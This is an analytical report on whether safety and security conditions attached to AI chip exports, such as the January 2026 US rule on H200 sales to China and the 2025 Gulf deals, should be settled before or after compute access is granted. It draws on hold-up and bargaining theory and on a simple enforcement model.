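# Safety and security conditions on AI compute: does it matter whether they are settled before or after access is granted?

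## What a compute transfer is and what conditions come with it

A compute transfer is a sale, licence or rental that gives a foreign government or company the use of specialised AI chips. "Compute" means processing power, whether it is supplied as hardware or over a network. Advanced AI models need these chips, and a few American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of the best ones. Foreign governments and companies that want them depend on a supplier abroad and on that supplier's government, which can refuse the export.

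Suppliers attach conditions to these transfers. The recipient has to meet some of them before the chips ship and keep meeting others for as long as the chips run. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how much that order matters. A supplier can refuse to send chips it still holds, but once it has sent them, it needs some other way to make the recipient keep its commitments.

### From the chipmaker to the remote customer

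Nvidia's H200, a processor for training and running large models, follows the usual route. Nvidia designs the chip and TSMC, a contract manufacturer, makes it in Taiwan. To send it to a buyer in China, Nvidia needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that controls exports. BIS and other agencies may review an application case by case, on its merits, or under a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse it unless the applicant can show grounds for an exception.

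A licensed H200 chip travels from Taiwan to China through the United States, where the government charges a 25 per cent tariff, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), and a laboratory tests a sample from the shipment. The chips take this route because, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), only exports from the United States get case-by-case review. The bureau still presumes denial for chips shipped from anywhere else.

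A server maker may then build the chips into machines. The chips end up with the "ultimate consignee", which is often the company that operates the data centre. The operator can use the chips for its own models or rent remote access to them to customers, a business known as infrastructure as a service. Those customers may be in another country and may have customers of their own.

An operator can close the account of a customer who rents compute, but a chip that has been sold keeps working whatever happens between buyer and supplier. However, the government that set the condition has to act through the operator, which is often a foreign company with its own interest in keeping the customer. Renting can also let a company use chips that it could not lawfully import. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)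 gave this as the reason for new limits, in November 2026, on data centres in third countries that serve Chinese companies. Chips that Chinese companies acquire outright were already covered. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that exporters have needed a licence since November 2023 to supply any company with headquarters in China, wherever its data centre is.

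### What suppliers ask for

The most basic condition is a ban on diversion, meaning the buyer must not pass the chips to a user or country that the supplier has not approved. Barred users can also reach chips over a network, so suppliers require "Know Your Customer" checks on whoever rents them and limit remote access. Some terms protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model and no longer needs the chips that produced it. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put export controls on certain weights themselves, but the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that May that it would not enforce the rule and has since removed its export classification for weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Terms attached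 to chips are now the main protection for weights. Reporting duties are also common, and some recipients pledge to invest in the supplier's economy, as Gulf governments have done in their deals with the United States.

Apart from the investment pledges, these are security conditions, which concern who gets hold of chips, weights and computing time. A safety condition would concern the models that the recipient builds. It might require the developer to test a new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, report serious incidents to a regulator, or keep a human in charge of certain decisions. Safety conditions are very rare in chip deals. The fullest published set of terms, the American rule for H200-class chips going to China, contains none.

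### The January 2026 rule on chips for China

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that the United States would allow H200 sales to China. Five weeks later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the terms and announced them in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The terms apply to chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance multiplies a chip's operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are below both limits.

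The applicant must make nine certifications to get case-by-case review. The table groups them by subject and separates prior actions, which must be completed before export, from continuing duties, which last after the chips arrive.

| Subject | Prior action | Continuing duty |
|---|---|---|
| Supply for US customers | The applicant reports its US sales, shows that US orders will face no delay, and shows that exports to China and Macau stay within 50 per cent of US shipments | None after delivery |
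| Chip performance | An independent US laboratory tests a sample from every shipment | None after delivery |
| End use | The applicant confirms that the chips are not for military, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons purposes | The recipient keeps the chips out of such uses |
| Customers | The applicant submits the operator's screening procedures and a list of intended remote users from eight places, including China, Russia and Iran | The operator screens customers and refuses barred ones |
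| Models | The applicant verifies the operator's undertakings | The operator sends no weights to undisclosed users without permission, and gives barred parties no remote access to algorithms trained on the chips |
| Physical security | The applicant describes the site's protection | The operator keeps that protection up (implied: BIS asks only for the description) |

Three of the nine certifications protect American buyers and have little to do with what happens in China. Under the 50 per cent cap, one H200 may go to China for every two that have gone to users in the United States since the chip went on sale.

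Most of the prior actions are paperwork. Before export, the applicant submits a description of how the operator will screen customers, but the screening itself starts only once there are customers. The laboratory test is the only step that requires an outsider to inspect something physical, and it covers less than BIS's announcement implied. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026) reported that, in the announcement, BIS said testing would verify each product's "performance and security". Under the rule, the laboratory confirms the chip's technical capabilities and functions, mainly its processing performance, memory and bandwidth, and no one tests an AI model.

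The ban on weapons uses comes closest to a safety condition, but it depends on what the user intends. A commercial developer whose chatbot turned out to give real help to a poisoner would not clearly have broken it. So there is almost no direct record of whether safety conditions on compute work. The evidence has to come from security conditions and from other fields where one side grants a benefit in return for promises.

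### What has shipped under the rule

Deliveries have lagged far behind approvals. In late February 2026, David Peters, the Commerce Department's head of export enforcement, told Congress that Nvidia had yet to sell a single H200 to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese firms, but none had received a delivery, Shepardson and Freifeld of Reuters reported. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, testified to "minimal exports," according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

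Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne. That was about 2 per cent of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data centre revenue that quarter. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these products to China, and gave no reason.

Chinese import approvals limited shipments more than American licences did. Two days after Kress spoke, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, published the licence records in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). BIS had approved 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). But the Chinese government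 wants Chinese companies to depend less on American technology and has withheld permission for large imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had each received about 10,000, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, a small fraction of the price of an H200. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of those sales, some of the chips may have come by other routes, or the figure, which comes from two anonymous sources, may be too high. In any of these cases, only some tens of thousands of licensed chips are known to have reached their users, most of them within the past few months, so the continuing duties have had little testing. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have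 also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia card that complies with the export limits, worth more than $35 billion at list prices, so much of the Nvidia hardware they are buying may come without the January terms.

### Four tests of an enforceable condition

A condition can be perfectly clear and still be unenforceable. To be enforceable it has to pass four tests:

- a breach can be detected;
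- the supplier can attribute it to a particular party;
- a penalty exists;
- the supplier would rather impose the penalty than let the breach pass.

Failing one of them is enough to sink a condition, and some simple arithmetic shows why. Let *d* be the chance that the supplier detects a breach, *a* the chance that it can then say who was responsible, *w* the chance that it then goes through with the penalty, and *L* the loss that the penalty would cause. A recipient that weighs only gains and losses will keep the condition when

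*d* × *a* × *w* × *L* > *G*,

where *G* is what it would gain from the breach. Suppose the supplier detects half of all breaches, attributes 80 per cent of those, and punishes half of the ones it has attributed. The product is 0.2, so the penalty has to cost the recipient more than five times what the breach is worth. If the supplier never punishes, no penalty is large enough.

Under the January rule, problems are easiest to detect while the chips are still in an American laboratory and hardest to detect once a customer is using them remotely from another city. BIS may check the certifications by any method. The rule sets no timetable for inspecting the data centre or for reports after delivery, although BIS can add terms to individual licences. Checks before export can also fail. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes New Matrix, a Beijing firm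 with an empty office and ties to a blacklisted company, Wise Road. The Commerce Department cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 servers. Officials either failed to detect the ties or knew about them and approved the firm anyway.

The more parties handle the chips, the harder it is to tell who is responsible for a violation. AsiaOne reported that some H200s have reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, and a diverted chip could have come from a distributor, a server assembler or the data centre. With rented compute, a barred user may be getting access through a customer whose paperwork was in order. The list of intended remote users helps only if someone outside the company can see who is logging in, because they can then question the operator about any user from one of the eight places who is not on the list.

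BIS can penalise a company by refusing its next licence or adding it to the agency's export control list, and American law provides for fines and prison. These penalties matter most to firms that want more American chips or do business in the United States. The only penalty that BIS spelled out in the January rule itself applies to the testing laboratory, whose approval BIS can withdraw at any time and for any reason.

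The supplier's willingness is the most doubtful of the four. Punishing a large Chinese buyer would cost Nvidia sales and the Treasury its 25 per cent, and could upset an arrangement that Washington negotiated with Beijing. In July 2026 Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained that the Commerce Department had added no Chinese company to the control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade, Shepardson and Freifeld reported. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. When BIS restated its licence requirement in May, it added that genuine data centre operators need not stop using the chips they already had, "until further notice". None of this shows that BIS learned of a breach of the January terms and left it unpunished.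 Meeks is a political opponent, and sparing operators who acted in good faith is ordinary practice. But a buyer would still notice the pattern when deciding how seriously to take its promises.

### The date of agreement and the date of performance

"Conditions before access" can mean that the parties agree the conditions before delivery, or that the recipient carries them out before delivery. The January rule requires all of its conditions to be agreed before delivery, but only some to be carried out by then. For example, an operator's screening procedures must be on file before a chip leaves the United States, but the operator must refuse barred customers whenever they apply, which may be three years later, when it already has the chips.

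Even prior actions can be delayed. An applicant can get case-by-case review without having the certifications ready, as long as it commits to submitting them before export. The licence can therefore come before the certifications, though both still come before the chips move. A company's status can also change after its licence is approved, which a check at the time of licensing cannot catch. Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, all approved buyers, appear on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, and some approved recipients joined that list only after BIS had cleared their licences, Inquisitr noted.

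Delivery also happens in stages. Morrison Foerster points out that US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips waiting there have already been exported, though their buyers cannot yet use them. The United States can no longer refuse to ship those chips, and the recipients have gained nothing that would make them grateful or dependent.

Timing is a bigger problem for safety conditions than for security conditions. A laboratory can measure a chip before export, but nobody can test a model until it is built, and the recipient needs the chips to build it. Before delivery, the recipient can adopt a testing policy, hire evaluators or admit inspectors to its existing work, but testing the new model has to wait. Some of the recipient's safety promises will therefore always be unfulfilled when the chips arrive, and a supplier that cares about safety has to decide how to hold the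 recipient to them.

There are four main views on when to settle the conditions. Those who favour conditions first want the supplier to settle its terms, and see as many as possible carried out, while it can still refuse to ship. Those who favour access first expect delivery to create dependence and goodwill that give the supplier more influence than a refusal would. A staged approach releases chips in batches, each depending on how the recipient behaved after the last. The fourth view, from research on international lending, is that recipients mostly meet the conditions they had their own reasons to want, so the choice of partner matters more than the order of steps.

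## The case for settling conditions before access

On a tour of the Gulf in May 2025, President Trump announced AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia said it would ship 18,000 advanced chips to Humain, a new company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. The American and Emirati governments announced a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. A week earlier, the administration had scrapped the Biden-era limits on chip exports without a replacement ready. Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025) described it as "forging ahead with deals before clear policy guidelines are in place". People who wanted security terms settled before access was granted now had to make their case in public.

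### The Gulf debate of 2025

Both agreements barred Chinese firms from using the chips, but only in general language. A working group of American and Emirati officials was to work out the detailed security requirements for the UAE afterwards. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, some unnamed senior members of the Trump administration argued that the United States should not announce the deals without legally binding provisions. Some officials from both the Trump and Biden administrations argued more broadly, in Bloomberg's paraphrase, that America could write the rules for as long as other countries coveted its chips, and should demand concessions and "ironclad security promises" before giving access to the best ones.

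People who spoke on the record gave similar reasons. Georgia Adamson, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Cipher Brief that once chips are exported, "you really are not getting them back anytime soon". Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to the research institute RAND, asked Axios how much control anyone has over hardware "sitting thousands of miles away in the desert". Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democrat on the House committee on China, wanted the spread of American AI to be "accompanied by strict national security safeguards", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmaker Criticizes Possible Chip Exports to UAE Saudi Arabia* (2025). Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* proposed that the final terms also require the Gulf states to scale back their use of Chinese AI technology.

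The most detailed version of this case is *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* by Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), two fellows at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. They argued that the United States probably had more leverage over the Gulf states than it would have for years to come, and should refuse any deal that did not give it the information and "ongoing leverage" to cut off chips after a violation. A company can meet some of their security terms before the first chip arrives, such as buying out its Chinese shareholders and removing Huawei networking equipment. Other terms apply for as long as the chips last, so the company can only promise in advance to report where the chips are, keep Chinese customers from training advanced models on them remotely, and ask permission before re-exporting them.

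David Sacks, the White House AI adviser who helped lead the talks, thought diversion was easy to prevent. He said one need only "send someone to a data center and count the server racks" to check that the chips were still there. Counting racks would reveal missing chips, but not who was using the rest over a network. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, told The Cipher Brief that remote use worried her more than smuggling, because a Chinese customer could hide behind a shell company, and that checks on customers "can't just be an on-paper regime".

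Sacks also made an argument that is harder to answer: if the United States held back, countries with AI ambitions would eventually buy from Chinese companies. His opponents replied that the American lead was large enough for Washington to bargain hard. Both sides were making claims about the Gulf states' fallback, meaning what they would get without a deal.

### Hold-up

Adamson and Goodrich described a loss of bargaining power that economists had studied since the 1970s. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, explained it with a printing press. The owner of the press leases it to a publisher for $5,500 a day. Running it costs $1,500 a day and paying off the purchase costs another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. The only other interested publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day.

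Before buying the press, the owner would turn down anything below $5,500 a day. Once the owner has paid for the press and installed it, the best alternative is $3,500. The publisher can then claim that business is bad and cut its offer to a little over $3,500, and the owner will accept because the other customer would pay less. By waiting until the press is installed, the publisher gains nearly $2,000 a day. Klein and colleagues called this the appropriation of "quasi-rents", which are what an installed asset earns beyond what it would earn elsewhere. Klein (1988), in *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership*, used the simpler term "hold-up".

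A written contract at $5,500 gives the owner only limited protection, because the publisher can break it and leave the owner to sue, which takes time and money. Klein and colleagues cite Westinghouse, which cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later the lawsuits were still going on, and the customers that had settled had accepted much less than their contracts entitled them to.

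Like the press owner, a chip supplier takes a step it cannot reverse and is in a weaker position afterwards. But the chipmaker has already been paid, so it has little to fear from a customer that turns difficult. The government that licensed the sale is the exposed party, because it wanted good conduct in return and gave up its power to refuse before most of that conduct was due. The parallel is therefore closer for security conditions than for price.

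Hold-up can also work in the other direction. The press owner can threaten to remove the press the night before an edition, and the threat works even if it is illegal, because the publisher would lose sales long before a court could act. A recipient that has built data centres around American chips is similarly exposed, and advocates of granting access first rely on this exposure.

### The obsolescing bargain

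Governments and foreign investors have faced this situation many times. The economist Raymond Vernon described the pattern, now known as the obsolescing bargain, in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004) sets out the steps. A mining company can choose among several countries and has skills that the host country lacks, so it gets generous terms. Then it builds the mine, which it cannot move. Local firms learn the business, the profits going abroad start to look excessive, and the government raises taxes, adds conditions or seizes the mine.

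Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal (2015), in *Host-MNC Relations in Resource-Rich Countries*, model this as hold-up, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a mine will earn 100, and the two sides split evenly whatever they gain by agreeing. Before construction, both get nothing if talks fail, so each takes 50. Once the company has put 30 into the mine, it loses that 30 to the government if talks fail. The same even split of the gains now leaves the government with 80 and the company with 20, purely because what each side gets if talks fail has changed.

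Companies know this and try to stop the government from changing the terms later. Mongolia's mining law of 1997 offered "stability agreements", which freeze the terms, typically for 20 to 60 years. Mongolia nevertheless introduced a windfall tax on mining profits in 2006, and Zambia did the same two years later. Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971. Eden and colleagues report that one American company, Kennecott, had built up allies inside and outside Chile and got nearly full compensation, while another, Anaconda, had built no alliances in the country and got nothing.

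In this comparison, the chip supplier is in the mining company's position because it delivers first. But the case for settling conditions first is weaker for chips than for mines, which keep producing for decades and which the host can learn to run. In *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, Kobrin (1987) studied 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries and did not find the built-in loss of bargaining power that is typical of mining and oil. Where technology kept changing, the foreign company's power faded very slowly and could even grow. AI chip technology also changes quickly. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put the chips' working life at three to five years and consider the threat to refuse future licences Washington's strongest tool.

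Mexico's dealings with foreign carmakers, which Eden and colleagues also describe, support both sides. The Mexican government had the most bargaining power before the carmakers entered, when they wanted access to its market, and less once they were inside and had ties to local firms. Advocates of settling conditions first would predict this for a government that controls access to something valuable. But the carmakers still had technology to deliver, and their power grew. A chip supplier has both a licence to grant and a next generation of chips to sell, and Mexico's experience alone does not show which matters more.

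### A model of asking early and asking late

A small bargaining model makes the disagreement more exact. It is an illustration, and the numbers are invented. It uses six quantities:

- *V* is the value of the chips to the recipient.
- *f* is the recipient's fallback, the value of what it gets without a deal.
- *c* is what the condition costs the recipient.
- *q* is the chance that the supplier would really refuse to sell if the recipient rejected the condition.
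- *w* is the value of what the supplier can still withhold after delivery, such as the next batch of chips.
- *p* is the chance that the supplier would really withhold it.

Here *w* is an amount, the counterpart of the loss *L* in the enforcement formula, and no longer a chance.

Suppose the supplier asks before access. A recipient that accepts ends up with *V* − *c*. If it says no, there is a chance *q* that it gets only its fallback, and a chance 1 − *q* that the supplier gives way and sells anyway. On average it can expect *V* − *q*(*V* − *f*). It does at least as well by accepting when

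*c* ≤ *q*(*V* − *f*).

Now suppose the supplier asks after access. The recipient already has the chips. Saying no puts only *w* at risk, and only with probability *p*, so it accepts when

*c* ≤ *p* × *w*.

Suppose the chips are worth 100, the fallback is worth 40, what the supplier can still withhold is worth 50, and the condition costs the recipient 20. The right-hand side of each formula is the highest cost the recipient would accept.

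| When the supplier asks | Chance that it carries out its threat | Ceiling | Condition costing 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | *q* = 1 | 60 | Accepted |
| Before access | *q* = 0.3 | 18 | Refused |
| After access | *p* = 0.3 | 15 | Refused |
| After access | *p* = 0.5 | 25 | Accepted |

A supplier that is certain to refuse the sale without its condition gets that condition by asking first. If it waits until the chips have arrived, and the recipient sees only a 30 per cent chance of a cut-off, it does not get the condition. However, asking first does not help a supplier whose threat to refuse is not credible enough. The recipient accepts the condition only if it sees at least a one-in-three chance of refusal, so at 30 per cent it rejects the condition.

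Most of the gap between 60 and 15 comes from credibility. If the supplier were certain to withhold the remaining 50, its ceiling after delivery would be 50, only 10 lower than before delivery. The other 35 comes from assuming that a supplier who would surely refuse a sale would probably not cut off a customer.

That assumption has some basis. All shipments of AI chips to the Gulf need an American licence, so an official can block a sale by withholding approval. To cut off an existing customer, the official needs evidence of a breach and has to defend the decision against a chipmaker with orders to fill. But the chipmaker also loses money when a first sale falls through, and a government that badly wants the deal will hesitate to block it at either stage.

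This may be why the officials in Bloomberg's report cared about the announcement as well as the shipment. Saudi Arabia and the UAE had together offered to invest $2.4 trillion in the United States. Once a president has announced a deal that large, the other side can reasonably doubt that he would abandon it over an audit clause, so *q* falls before any chips ship. A working group that writes the rules after the announcement is therefore bargaining after *q* has fallen, even if it finishes before the first delivery.

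The early ceiling also depends on the fallback. If Huawei's chips improved enough to raise *f* from 40 to 80, the ceiling would drop to 20 even for a supplier that was certain to refuse, and any condition above that would fail. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought American leverage was near its peak and wanted to use it while it lasted. Sacks also thought the American lead was shrinking, and concluded that the United States should sell before its customers went elsewhere.

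### What a signature adds

Signing a condition before delivery doesn't guarantee that the recipient will comply afterwards. Suppose the condition is a duty to screen remote customers, which costs the recipient 20 in lost business once the chips are running. If the supplier holds firm, the recipient signs, because 20 is well below 60. Once the chips have arrived, the recipient can reconsider the duty, and it now compares 20 with 15, so it has an incentive to sign and then stop screening.

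A buyer also risks less by breaching a condition quietly than by refusing it openly, because the supplier notices a refusal at once. If the supplier detects and attributes only 40 per cent of breaches, as in the earlier enforcement example, the expected loss from a breach falls from 15 to 6. Lawfare reported that Egan and her colleague James Sanders found "significant verification challenges" in the January 2026 rule on chips for China, because buyers can redirect chips once they are inside the country.

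The signature adds a further loss, *r*, that the recipient suffers for breaking its word, through legal penalties and a damaged reputation. If the breach is open, *r* has to be at least 5 to close the gap between 15 and 20. If it is hidden, the supplier has only a 40 per cent chance of detecting and attributing it, so 0.4 × (15 + *r*) has to reach 20, and *r* has to be at least 35. Better inspection can therefore strengthen a promise as much as harsher penalties can.

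Legal penalties work better against companies than against states. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal point out that a government and a foreign investor can agree to settle disputes under New York or London law, but no court there can impose a substantial penalty on a sovereign state. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy suggested that any large shipments go to American companies' subsidiaries or joint ventures, so that the US government could hold an American firm responsible.

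Reputation can do more, and Klein and colleagues think businesses mostly rely on it. A firm keeps its word if honest dealing will earn it more over the years than one breach would. But in the last round, a firm that knows the relationship is about to end has no future earnings from it to lose by cheating. A partner that can see the end coming then has no reason to trust the firm in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A recipient that expects to switch to Chinese or domestically made chips in three years is approaching its last round with the American supplier.

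One remedy is a deposit that the cheater forfeits. Klein and colleagues found an example at Tastee-Freez, an American chain of soft ice cream shops. Franchisees had to buy nearly all of their equipment, but the company rented them a patented feeder for a dollar a month. The rest of the equipment had little resale value without the feeder, so a franchisee that let quality slip stood to lose most of what it had spent.

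Prior actions avoid much of this difficulty. A recipient that removes Huawei equipment before the chips ship bears the cost while the ceiling is still 60, and the supplier can inspect the result. The recipient may still reverse the step later or comply only on paper. In 2024 G42, the leading Emirati AI company, gave up its holdings in Chinese firms such as ByteDance, and doing so helped it win a $1.5 billion investment from Microsoft. According to Lawfare, control of the holdings has since passed to a new investment vehicle under the UAE's national security adviser, who also controls G42.

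### Terms that nobody can write in advance

A supplier cannot ask for a term it has not thought of. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) argued that people have limited foresight and that "all complex contracts are incomplete" as a result. He contrasted theories about setting the right incentives before signing with his own work on how the parties manage the relationship afterwards. If he is right, no supplier can settle everything before access, however strong its position.

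A contract formula meant to cover future conditions can make things worse. In 1919 General Motors signed a ten-year contract with Fisher Body, which needed special machines to make closed car bodies. To protect Fisher's investment, General Motors promised to buy almost all its closed bodies from Fisher. To stop Fisher from exploiting that promise, the contract set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent. Demand for closed cars then soared, Fisher made far more bodies with the same capital, and General Motors thought it was overpaying. It bought the rest of Fisher in 1926. Klein and colleagues treat this as a case of hold-up, but the economist Ronald Coase later disputed their account, so the case is better used as an illustration than as proof.

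The chip deals soon produced gaps too. The UAE's preliminary agreement allowed it 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. In a letter to the Commerce Department published by the House Select Committee on China (2025), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, pointed out that chips keep getting faster, so a cap on the number of chips allows more computing power every year. He wanted the cap to limit total computing power instead.

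Sales to Chinese companies' data centres outside China left another gap. Moolenaar called it a loophole when he welcomed the May 2026 licence guidance (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026), but some operators already had the chips by then. Safety terms would become outdated even faster, because the tests worth running depend on what the next models can do.

Advocates of conditions first can reply that the parties can at least agree early on how to handle surprises. Chichilnisky-Heal and Heal cite research showing that a contract can prevent some hold-ups by specifying how its terms will change if, for example, the price of copper rises. Sauvant and Wells (2021), in *Obsolescence of the obsolescing bargain*, argue that investment treaties now make it hard for governments to renegotiate mining contracts, so the first contract has to provide for possible future events. Moolenaar's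 cap on computing power would work this way, because it would stay the same when Nvidia released a faster chip.

Ownership matters when something happens that no formula covers. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, give the example of a publisher who wants a second print run that the contract does not mention. The owner of the press decides whether to print it. They call the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open a residual right. A supplier keeps the residual rights if it rents out its chips and gives them to the recipient if it sells them. Under the UAE's preliminary agreement, American companies would have 80 per cent of the chips and G42 the rest, so Americans would decide most of what the agreement left open. But an American data centre in Abu Dhabi is also a large foreign investment that is hard to move, which puts its owner in the position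 of Vernon's mining company.

An owner may also sell a residual right. In the model, when a supplier asks for its condition after delivery, the cost of 20 exceeds the ceiling of 15. The supplier can make up the difference by offering something worth 5, such as earlier delivery of the next chips. A supplier that asks late may therefore still get its condition but have to pay for it.

Moolenaar proposed a more direct solution in his letter, writing that "security must be foundational to any deal" and that agreements must "preserve U.S. flexibility to revise terms as threats evolve". A deal can do both if the parties settle early who may change the terms later. After delivery, though, the supplier can enforce a revised term, like any other condition, only with what it can still withhold. The recipient will also count the risk of new demands against the deal. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy concede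 that a power to cut off chips is "exactly what foreign governments will want to avoid". Suppose the original condition is a burden of 20 to the recipient, and the risk of future demands adds 30. If the supplier is certain to refuse the sale unless it gets both the condition and the right to revise it, the recipient can still accept, because the total of 50 is below the ceiling of 60. If the chance of refusal is only one half, the ceiling is 30, and the recipient rejects the package although it would have accepted the original condition alone.

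## The case for granting access first

A country that rejects the supplier's terms still wants chips and can look for them elsewhere. David Sacks based his defence of the Gulf deals on that point. In Saudi Arabia in May 2025, he said the United States needed friends like the kingdom "to want to build on our tech", according to NDTV. He wanted to sell quickly and widely, with security provisions attached.

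Fortune (2025) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said export controls encourage China to develop its own chips and called them a "failure" that had cost American companies billions of dollars in sales. Supporters of the Gulf deals said the deals had pulled important undecided states out of the "arms of China", according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*.

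Supporters of granting access first argue that a country comes to depend on American chips once it starts using them. It trains its engineers on them, writes software for them and plans its next data centre around them, so changing supplier later costs far more than choosing another one at the start would have. The United States can then ask for safety and security conditions that the country would have refused when it had no chips to lose. If the United States spends a year negotiating first, the country may sign with Huawei, and China will gain that leverage instead.

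The Trump administration has turned this argument into a programme. An executive order of July 2025 set up the American AI Exports Program to promote "full-stack" packages, which the law firm Steptoe says contain chips and servers, AI models, security software, data systems, and cloud and networking services. William Kimmitt, the under secretary for international trade, said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that America's lead in AI depended on being able to sell the technology to its allies. Groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by the end-of-June deadline, according to the department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026).

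Approved groups get faster export licence reviews and priority for federal credit, according to the law firm Baker Botts. A faster review gives officials less time to ask for conditions. But the package also includes cloud services, model updates and security software, which American companies have to keep supplying after the first delivery.

### Dependence as leverage

The economist Albert Hirschman set out the theory behind this in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He argued that a country gains influence over a trading partner because it can cut off the trade. That influence is greater when the partner gains more from the trade and would find its loss harder and slower to adjust to. In the 1930s, Germany bought a large share of the exports of several small countries in south-eastern Europe. They would have struggled to replace Germany as a customer, while Germany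 could have managed without any one of them. Hirschman added that trade creates groups in the dependent country that rely on it for their income and press their government to stay on good terms with the other country.

Hold-up theory leads to a similar conclusion, because a recipient that has built data centres around one supplier's chips is also vulnerable to hold-up. In the bargaining model, the value of what the supplier can still withhold (*w*) may be larger after delivery than before.

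The small countries Hirschman studied had a new harvest to sell every year, so Germany could threaten every year to stop buying. A recipient of chips can keep using the ones it has, so its supplier can threaten to withhold only new generations of chips, repairs and services. A country that plans only one data centre is therefore much less exposed than one that expects to keep expanding.

### What long negotiations cost

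In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon gave a reason to avoid settling everything in advance. States that want to cooperate must first agree on terms and then enforce them. If they expect to deal with each other for a long time, enforcement gets easier, because a state that cheats has more future benefits to lose. But agreement gets harder, because each side will have to live with the terms for years and so has more reason to hold out for better ones.

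Suppose, as an invented example, that the chips are worth 100 to the recipient over four years, or about 2 a month, and that every month of talks is a month of use lost. If the recipient could avoid a condition that would leave it 20 worse off, it would gain by holding out for up to nearly ten months. If the condition covered a longer programme and would leave it 50 worse off, it could hold out for up to two years.

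Chips lose value quickly, so waiting is expensive. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in January 2026 that advanced chips have a short period of peak performance and that regulatory delays "can significantly erode the return on investment". He wanted the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements and a delivery timetable. Buyers could then start to comply before applying, which would save time without requiring access to be granted first.

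The loss Soliman describes falls mainly on whoever is building the data centre. If Nvidia can sell the same chips to another customer in the meantime, the recipient has more reason to hurry than the supplier, and a patient supplier can get better terms by waiting. Fearon's argument supports granting access first only when delay hurts the supplier more than the recipient, for example because a rival is about to win the contract.

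If the chips ship first, the two sides still have to agree on the safety and security terms, and the recipient has little reason to hurry because it already has working chips.

### How good the Chinese alternative is

The threat of losing customers to China depends on what China can sell. Epoch AI, a research group, compared the total output of Nvidia and Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. It measured output in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

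| Estimates for 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips produced | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of a leading chip (Ascend 950DT and B300) | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Memory bandwidth of the same chips | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |
| Approximate price of the same chips | $20,000 | $40,000 |

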